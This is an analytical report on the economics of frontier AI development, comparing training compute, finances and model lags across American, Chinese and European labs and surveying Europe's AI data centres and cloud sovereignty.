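6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million accelerator-hours to train V3. Its chips did about 33% of the roughly 10²⁵ operations they could have done in that time at full speed.

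Estimates for the newest models are less certain because the leading labs have stopped reporting their models' sizes (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it one of the largest runs then known. Larger runs have not since become the norm. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out larger runs for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

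A gigawatt campus of B200s could do 10²⁶ operations in a little over four days. California law also uses that number as a threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it, but most recent Claude models are below it too, so being below it is weak evidence of how good a lab is.

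Labs cannot keep enlarging their training runs by making them longer. The training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a lab that started later, with better chips and methods, could finish with a stronger model. Further growth would have to come from more or faster chips, which favours labs that have already reserved them.

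### One run against a year's budget

The gigawatt campus costs about $6 billion a year for servers, buildings and electricity. That is about $2 an hour for each of its 341,000 accelerators. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation needs 35 million accelerator-hours:

35 million × $2 ≈ $70 million

A lab that rents its accelerators would pay more, perhaps twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. Ten runs at $70 million each would still be only about a sixth of the training spending.

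Most of the rest pays for experiments to work out what to do in the final run. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI. At the Chinese lab MiniMax, final runs used about 12% of research computing in 2025, excluding its video models, though Epoch AI gives a range of 6% to 24%. At 12%, a $70 million final run implies nearly $600 million of research computing in total.

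DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 has the same limitation. It covers only the rental value of the accelerators for the final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. A government that budgeted only that amount for a lab would spend it all before the final run began.

The best public accounts of a frontier lab are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell its shares to the public. The table uses figures from the filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

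| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |

Anthropic's total operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion, based on its revenue and operating loss. Slightly more than half went on computing, which includes inference for customers as well as research. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash loss from revaluing convertible notes as the company's value rose.

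Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025, but only $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit. A newcomer starts with no revenue, so investors or taxpayers would have to provide around $18 billion for it to match Anthropic's computing for a year.

The leaders' budgets are also growing quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has signed about $800 billion of computing commitments, including $161 billion for leases of Google's TPUs and $115 billion with Google's cloud business. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would need nearly 12 years of revenue to cover them. Anthropic is therefore counting on much more growth, and a long slump would hurt it badly.

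### Why a lab may be easy to copy

Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that frontier labs had "no moat". Later events have partly supported that claim. Seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched it, scoring 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5 on a combined measure by SemiAnalysis. V3 also outperformed the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computing, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

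The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's underlying report put the fall at about 13-fold a year. This is the price users pay, but training benefits from many of the same improvements in chips and methods. A follower also knows which approaches worked and can skip much of the leaders' trial and error.

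A lab can also learn from its rivals through distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation transfers some skills at very low cost, but it only works on models the follower can access, and the follower does not learn from it how to make the next advance.

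### Why it may be hard

Woodward and Rogoyski cite 2024 estimates that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, or 8 to 43 over three years. McCandlish's figures suggest that single runs have grown more slowly since then, but the tripling of OpenAI's computing budget is within the 2 to 3.5 range. A newcomer that raises enough for one good model will need several times as much for the next one.

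A newcomer may also be unable to get chips in time even if it has the money, as Google found when it asked TSMC for more. Experienced people are just as scarce, because only a few labs have trained frontier models. A newcomer has to hire from those labs, and in 2025 Meta reportedly made some researchers offers worth more than $100 million.

The leading labs also have better models than the ones their rivals can study. Anthropic's newly published data includes internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it has not released. 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked improvement on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. The labs can use these models for their own research, while rivals cannot distil them.

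That matters more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Suppose AI makes a leader's research 50% faster while a follower continues at the old speed. In a year, the leader makes 18 months of progress and the follower makes 12, so a four-month lag grows to ten months.

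Nobody outside the labs knows whether 50% is realistic. The evaluation group METR examined the question with unusual access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things about this that its rivals don't. Followers can also use AI for research, including the leaders' public coding tools, so their disadvantage depends on how much better the leaders' internal models are.

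### The lag in months

Since most Chinese labs publish their models' parameters, the gap between open-weight and closed models is the best measure of how far followers lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

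Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The measured lag depends heavily on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Labs can tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or by letting its questions slip into the training data. Buyers should therefore trust private tests more, and tests on their own work most of all.

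Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers found a wide gap of this kind in July 2026. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

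A model half a year behind the frontier can still do a lot. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Why matching an old score is not keeping pace

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. A finished model stays the same, so the lag grows by a day every day until the next release.

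This explains much of the difference between Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other lab had released an open model in between, the lag would have grown from 95 to 195 days before falling to 64. Users of open models would have faced an average lag of 145 days over that period, or nearly five months.

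A follower's lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows, if the frontier is speeding up. The closed frontier passed Ergo's score of 323 in early June 2026 and Kimi's 337 around the start of September, and stood at 368 in December. It therefore gained roughly 14 points in the first three months and 31 in the next three. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and a point may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

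Older tests make followers look better because scores cannot go above 100%, so once the leaders are close to that, the gap can only narrow. SemiAnalysis therefore compares models using the tests of each period. Open models closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, but by then the leaders had GPT-4o and were being measured on harder tests. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

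Forecasts that open models will catch up tend to extend the recent trend in a straight line. In *Prediction*, from the AI software vendor Doubleword, Dborin used this approach to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

How much the lag matters depends on the customer. A company that sorts invoices can use last year's model and pay much less. Customers with harder work seem to switch quickly to better models. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to weaker models at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. If a few months of relatively weak models can hurt a leader, a newcomer that is always four months behind will find it hard to charge frontier prices.

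### American and Chinese labs

Although the United States and China together dominate frontier AI, they are far from equal.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Recent fundraising | $122 billion (OpenAI), $65 billion (Anthropic) | about $0.6 billion each (Z.ai, MiniMax) |
| Leading AI researchers working there, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
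| Leading AI researchers with a first degree from there, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 323 (Amazon Ergo) | 337 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

China is weakest in compute. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. China's share, about a tenth, is roughly 1.7 million, or around 750,000 B200s. That would fill a little over two one-gigawatt campuses. This is only a rough guide, because the shares from Bogaart and colleagues cover a slightly different stock of chips. Smuggling adds some more. According to Stewart, trade data suggests that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia, but that is small beside OpenAI's $50 billion for a single year.

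The American fundraising figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and each covers one round. Z.ai and MiniMax raised their money when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. China's large technology companies have far more money. In 2025, Alibaba alone pledged to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. But the American labs also earn more from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

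China's position is strongest in talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that nearly half of the researchers with papers at a leading conference had taken their first degree in China, though many then moved to the United States. DeepSeek shows that China no longer depends on bringing them back. The Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

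Chinese labs also publish far more. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), which runs to August, lists only Chinese open-weight models for 2026. Labs that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves gain users by releasing models openly, and other companies pay for the inference. Open release gives away less than it seems to, because none of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its training data. Anyone who downloads Kimi can run and adapt it, but would still have to learn how to make its successor.

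Closed labs see how millions of people use their models, while the developer of a downloaded model usually gets no such data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning from this feedback will be the first clear technical area where closed labs dominate. That would make the lead of labs with many paying users harder to close with money alone.

Chinese labs are only three to seven months behind the leaders despite having much less compute. This is partly because their engineering is efficient and partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. If the leaders kept their best models for internal use, Chinese labs would lose the second advantage, and comparing public models would no longer show how far behind they were.

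### Well-funded labs that fell behind

Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 accelerators, one of the largest at the time. On 7 March 2024 it announced a model that came close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Although the model scored well, Inflection's small user base was a warning sign. Its free assistant had only about a million daily users, far fewer than ChatGPT, and brought in very little revenue.

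Meta had far more money than Inflection, and its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed its users. A special version tuned for conversation ranked near the top of a popular leaderboard, but the version Meta released did much worse. An earlier sign of trouble was that most of the researchers who created the original Llama had already left. After the release, Meta delayed the largest model in the family. It responded to the setback by spending $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hiring its chief executive to lead a new lab. Meta competes again with its Muse models, which shows that a rich company can return, but it lost about a year.

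xAI, the lab that grew fastest, has also had trouble. By late 2025 it probably ranked fifth among the leading labs in compute, according to Epoch AI, and by February 2026 half of its twelve founders had left. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its computing capacity to Google and Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). Renting so much capacity to competitors may be a sensible way to earn money from data centres, but it suggests that xAI has more than it needs for its own models and customers.

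Investors or ministers watching a new lab should therefore pay more attention to departures of senior researchers, delayed releases and the number of paying users than to the scores it announces or the number of accelerators it has. They should also ask for results on tests the lab has never seen. Problems in any of these will probably appear months before the lab has to raise money again, while there is still time to replace its managers or find it a partner.

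## Europe's AI developers compared with the leading labs

Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, is the closest Europe has to a frontier lab. Its best model, Large 4, scores 26 on the current Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai scored 32. The American labs' budgets explain much of their lead. Z.ai's lead over Mistral is harder to explain, because the United States put the company on an export blacklist in January 2025.

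### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the model's parameters on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It is a big improvement over Mistral's next-best model on the index, Medium 3.5, which scores only 5. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) ranks the preview as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

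Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, partly because it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 40% for GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis had just measured Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67% on the same benchmark, but Mistral could leave it out because Kimi's parameters were not yet public. Moonshot published them six days later.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity. But Mistral's own chart puts it at 51% on a cybersecurity index, behind models from Xiaomi (56%) and DeepSeek (57%). Large 4 scores highest on one part of that index, in which a model must reproduce and then repair a real software flaw. Several closed models score near zero on that part because they refuse the task, so Maier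 (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, treats the result as partly a measure of refusal policies.

Mistral's Large 4 is also weak on price, at $2.06 per task in the index, though that is half the cost of the preview. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27 per task, so a customer considering only quality and price would choose it over Large 4.

### Training compute and the California threshold

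Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators in its own data centres. It has not said how long the training took, but the size of the cluster limits the possibilities. At the B200's speed and 35% utilisation:

3,800 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2.6 × 10²³ a day

Six months of that would come to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's size suggests a lower figure. If it learned from 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess based on similar models:

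6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reinforcement learning adds to this, so the total is probably between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The same method gives about 7 × 10²⁴ for Z.ai's GLM-5, from early 2026, whose successor still beats Large 4. Mistral's final training run was therefore probably no smaller than those of some better Chinese models.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Schwab and colleagues found that by 30 July 2026 no developer based outside the United States and China had trained a model with that much compute. They relied on outsiders' estimates, because companies rarely publish their own figures, and they counted Google DeepMind as American although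 its headquarters are in London. Large 4 came out later but almost certainly does not change the result, since its cluster would have needed nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, though calculating at lower precision could halve that time.

By this threshold, no European company has carried out a training run on the largest scale. Being below it is weaker evidence about a model's quality, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 are also below it, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed. Mistral may soon be able to cross it. In March 2026 the company borrowed $830 million to equip a site south of Paris with 13,800 newer accelerators. At the same effective speed, they would reach 10²⁶ in about three and a half months.

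### Selling control to firms and governments

Mistral markets itself mainly to large organisations that want to run AI on machines they control. Customers can install its models on their own servers and use its Forge software to train versions on their own data. Mistral says in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Stock told Fortune that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for business continuity, because they worry that someone could cut off their access to a closed model.

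Public buyers increasingly make the same argument. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) examined 22 decisions by European public bodies to replace standard software. Before 2020, these bodies mostly cited cost and dependence on one vendor, but afterwards they mostly cited digital sovereignty. The cases are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they don't show how common such decisions are. Seeking independence also doesn't always bring revenue to European companies. Of the five decisions from 2024 and 2025, only two named European private suppliers as part of the solution, and the other three relied on open-source software.

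Mistral's approach has attracted investors. ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 and put in €1.3 billion itself, for about 11% of the company. A year later Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. One of the other lead investors was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up to keep large technology companies from having to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

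The table compares Mistral with Anthropic and Z.ai. The compute figures for Mistral and Z.ai are estimates, while Anthropic's comes from McCandlish's disclosure. The revenue figures cover different periods.

| Measure | Mistral | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score, October 2026 | 26 | 58 | 32 |
| Training compute | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Large 4) | below 10²⁶ FLOP for most 2026 models | about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (GLM-5) |
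| Staff | several hundred, early 2026 | several thousand | about 880, mid-2025 |
| Revenue | over $400 million a year, rate in early 2026 | $16.3 billion, first half of 2026 | about $100 million, 2025 |
| Large funding round, 2026 | €3 billion | $65 billion | about $0.6 billion |
| Data centres | 10 MW for Large 4; 44 MW site near Paris | about 1 GW at one Amazon site | undisclosed |

Anthropic raised nearly 19 times as much in one round as Mistral did, and Mistral raised nearly six times as much as Z.ai did from its stock market listing. Mistral also has limited control over its own technology, since its chips come from Nvidia, one of its investors. In *‘Getting control where we can’*, Gerut (2026) describes Mistral's co-founder Timothée Lacroix arguing for European control while most of the chips come from the United States.

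### Google DeepMind

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. The combined group, Google DeepMind, now develops the Gemini models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the October index, almost twice Large 4's score.

Google DeepMind has large research teams in London and others in Paris and Zurich, so Europe, counting Britain and Switzerland, has people who can build frontier models. But Google owns the results, pays for the computing and decides who may use the models. The British government can tax the staff and regulate the office, but it could not keep Gemini running if Google or the US government withdrew it. The EU benefits less directly, as researchers trained at the lab sometimes leave to start companies.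 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, did so, while his two co-founders came from Meta.

### Specialists, new labs and Aleph Alpha

Some of Europe's most successful AI companies do not compete with ChatGPT. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, Germany, makes image models called FLUX. Its founders helped create Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators. In December 2025 the company, which had only about 50 employees, raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. Helsing, in Munich, makes military software and attack drones for governments that prefer to buy such systems from within Europe. Investors valued it at €12 billion in June 2025.

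Some newer companies expect today's methods to reach their limits and are developing alternatives. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris, which works on "world models" that learn to predict how physical surroundings change. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, before it had a product. In London, the former DeepMind researcher David Silver raised a similar sum for Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning. Neither company has yet shown that its approach can compete with large language models.

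Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's hope to rival OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, but much of this was research money and promised orders, not equity. Within a year it had stopped competing on large models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, including other labs' models. Its founder said having a European language model was not enough of a business. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere agreed to take it over, with financial backing from the German retail group Schwarz.

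### OpenEuroLLM and other public projects

Public model projects in Europe have worked on a far smaller scale. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres led from Prague, started in February 2025 with €37.4 million for three years. It is developing open models for all the EU's official languages and gets its computing time separately, from the EU's supercomputers. Anthropic spends more than its whole budget on computing in a day:

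$8.9 billion ÷ 181 days ≈ $49 million a day

€37.4 million ≈ $43 million

In its first year the project mainly produced datasets, tests and small reference models of up to about 2 billion parameters. These help other researchers, particularly those working on smaller languages, but no company would buy them in place of Claude or Large 4.

The European Commission has also run competitions for AI developers. In 2024 four companies won its Large AI Grand Challenge and shared €1 million and 8 million accelerator-hours. One winner, Latvia's Tilde, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025. Tilde trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which implies 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, an amount Mistral's cluster could perform in less than two days. The Commission announced a broader Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and followed it with a challenge to build an open model of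 at least 400 billion parameters. Neither has yet produced a model near the frontier.

Switzerland's Apertus shows that a public project can get more computing than this. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate for GLM-5. Yet Apertus performed only about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then more than a year old, and far worse than GLM-5. Its developers had stricter rules on training data and did much less reinforcement learning. A government that paid only for supercomputer time would probably get a similar result.

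### Explanations for the gap

*Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* argues that Mistral lost ground because it had too little computing power and funding. These causes are hard to separate, because labs spend most of their money on computing. A big funding round should soon end a shortage of capital, but the effects of a late start in computing should last longer, because a lab has to wait for chips, power and buildings before it can gain experience with them.

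Mistral's score rose from 5 to 26 after it trained on its own 3,800-accelerator cluster, but it also made the model much larger and did more reinforcement learning, so the extra computing power alone does not explain the gain. The new cluster and the €3 billion will soon provide a partial test of what has held Mistral back. If they bring it level with the Chinese labs during 2027, the main problem was probably a lack of resources. Otherwise, it lacks something else, most likely experience in training and reinforcement learning. The comparison with Z.ai is already slight evidence for this second explanation.

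Venture capital is scarcer in Europe, especially for companies at later stages. AMI Labs raised a billion dollars on its founder's reputation, but no European lab has raised the tens of billions that American labs now spend, and probably none could without much higher revenue.

A fragmented market would make it harder for European labs to earn that revenue. The EU has 24 official languages and 27 sets of national rules for areas such as taxes and public purchasing. If fragmentation were the main cause, labs from large single-language markets should do better at the same level of funding. Canada's Cohere has easy access to English-speaking customers but is also below the SB 53 threshold, which is slight evidence against this explanation. American labs sell the same model across Europe, although they had a large home market to grow in first. Sales figures by country for comparable products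 would be better evidence, but the labs publish few of them.

Researchers who want higher pay can leave Europe or stay and work for American companies. Career records would show which is more common, but many known cases involve researchers who stayed. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to open its own office there, and Meta hired all three six months later, so they could work for three American employers without leaving the city. Better universities would not solve this, since Europe already trains such people, but a European lab with enough computing power and competitive pay might attract them.

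Regulation is a weak explanation for the American labs' lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before the EU's AI Act imposed duties on general-purpose models. American labs that sell in Europe must follow the same rules, and the United Kingdom, which is outside the Act, has no British-owned frontier lab either. The EU's data protection law is older and could have discouraged companies from collecting training data, but the evidence so far is mostly complaints from companies, rather than cases of European labs moving their training abroad or leaving out useful data for legal reasons. The AI Act may matter more from now on. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a small lab like Mistral can face extra duties that cost it proportionally more than they cost Google.

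Foreign acquisitions have moved ownership of AI companies out of Europe. Google bought DeepMind, and in 2024 the American chipmaker AMD paid $665 million for Finland's Silo AI, which had trained models for Nordic languages. It is unclear whether acquisitions caused the gap, because these companies might not have reached the frontier alone. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Few European investors would have done the same. Britain lost control of DeepMind when Google bought it, but the purchase may also be why the lab is still at the frontier.

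The best-supported explanation for the American labs' lead is that they got large amounts of capital and computing power early, then used their revenue to buy more. This does not explain why several Chinese labs are also ahead of Mistral despite limited access to chips. Plausible reasons are that China has more researchers and many competing labs that publish their methods and learn from one another, but nobody has measured how much these factors matter.

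### Whether Europe should specialise

Europe has a fraction of the leaders' resources, so it could concentrate on fields where it has customers and data, such as factories, medicine, defence and its own languages. Inspecting welds in a factory, for example, does not require a model that can prove theorems. Black Forest Labs became a leader in image generation with a small team. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* similarly argues that Mistral is far behind in the race for the best models but can find a market by repositioning itself.

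The counterargument is that general models keep taking over specialised markets. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model largely on financial documents. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, without such training, beat it on several financial tasks. At a yearly translation contest in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in 9 of 11 language pairs, competing against systems built only for translation. In August 2025 a Gemini model entered a popular image-editing ranking in first place, far ahead of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.

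In each of these cases, the general model's owner could get similar training data and sell to the same customers through the same website. Helsing is better protected because it also builds drones, which armies take years to approve. A hospital supplier with exclusive patient data and a certified medical device has similar protection. Mistral is protected by its customers' wish for control, but less securely, because they can also install Chinese open models, which are currently better. Stock argues that customers should not trust Chinese models because they might leak secrets or come under export controls. Mistral's revenue will depend heavily on how many buyers agree with him.

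Companies that specialise still need a general model, because most specialised products now start from one. Mistral plans to use Large 4 as the base for a new generation of specialised models. Many European start-ups build on closed American models and would lose their product if they lost access. Even a company that has downloaded an open model depends on Mistral or a Chinese lab for the next one.

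## AI data centres in Europe: capacity, ownership and plans

Europe's AI data centres of 10 MW or more will total about 2 GW by the end of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, has about half as much. The forecast includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's total is smaller, and American companies own or rent a good part of it.

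### Europe's share of world compute

The most quoted figures put the United States at 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the EU at less than 5%. The Japanese bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) labels them as estimates for 2025–26 and credits Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. But the American and Chinese shares are Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, so they are about a year and a half old. Epoch AI is a non-profit whose largest funder has been the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

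Epoch AI built that dataset of GPU clusters from public sources, and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's total. It misses many small or undisclosed clusters. It also sorts clusters by location, so a Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts as Swedish.

| Estimate | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | under 5% (EU) |
| Chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | – |
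| AI Futures Project, for 2026 | 87% | 11% | part of the remaining 2% |
| Europe 2031, current | – | – | roughly 5% |

The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit funded by donations, and Europe 2031 quotes its figures as a rival estimate. Europe 2031 also estimates that Europe's share has fallen from 6–7% in early 2025. Five per cent is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish it from 3%. The chip import data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026, is a good place to start for a more current number, because customs records also cover chips in unannounced data centres.

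### Located, owned, run and governed in Europe

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The EU's five largest cloud providers are also all American, according to a European Commission report described in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

The table applies four tests to cloud services located in the EU.

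| Service | European owner | European operator | Only European law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud in Frankfurt | no | no | no |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, Brandenburg | no | staff based in the EU, employed by Amazon | no |
| Bleu, France | yes (Orange and Capgemini) | yes, with Microsoft's software | that is the aim, but updates come from Microsoft |
| STACKIT, Germany | yes (Schwarz Group) | yes | probably, though the group has shops in the United States |

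Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order Microsoft to hand over data that it controls, even if the data are stored in Europe. If American prosecutors suspected a German engineering firm of bribery, and the firm kept its email in Microsoft's Frankfurt data centre, they could obtain a warrant and serve it on Microsoft in the United States. Microsoft would have to hand over the emails, which its staff could retrieve without going to Germany.

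Under EU data protection law, a foreign court's order is not on its own grounds for handing over personal data, so Microsoft could break European law by obeying American law. Microsoft can ask the American court to weigh this conflict, but the court may still enforce the warrant and forbid the company to tell its customer. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, but said this had not happened.

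Encryption helps if only the customer holds the key, because Microsoft could then hand over only scrambled data. Encryption helps less with AI, because a model normally has to work on readable text. European ownership lowers the risk but does not remove it, because the CLOUD Act can also apply to European providers that do enough business in the United States.

### Private campuses

The sizes and dates below are the companies' own, mostly from 2025, so some projects may have slipped.

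| Region | Running | Being built or under contract | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, near Paris (44 MW when full) | Sesterce, Alixan | Fouju, near Paris (1.4 GW, from 2028); Fluidstack (1 GW) |
| Nordic countries | Nebius, Mäntsälä, Finland (up to 75 MW) | Nscale and Aker, Narvik, Norway (230 MW) | Brookfield, Strängnäs, Sweden (750 MW) |
| Germany | Deutsche Telekom, Munich (about 10,000 accelerators) | Schwarz Group, Lübbenau (first phase due by the end of 2027) | much of the 6 GW that E.ON is working to connect by 2030 |
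| United Kingdom | CoreWeave, Crawley and London | Nscale, Loughton (about 23,000 accelerators, from 2027) | Blackstone, near Blyth |

*EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Sesterce, a start-up from Marseille, announced its building permit in July 2026. The permit puts it ahead of the much larger French projects in the last column.

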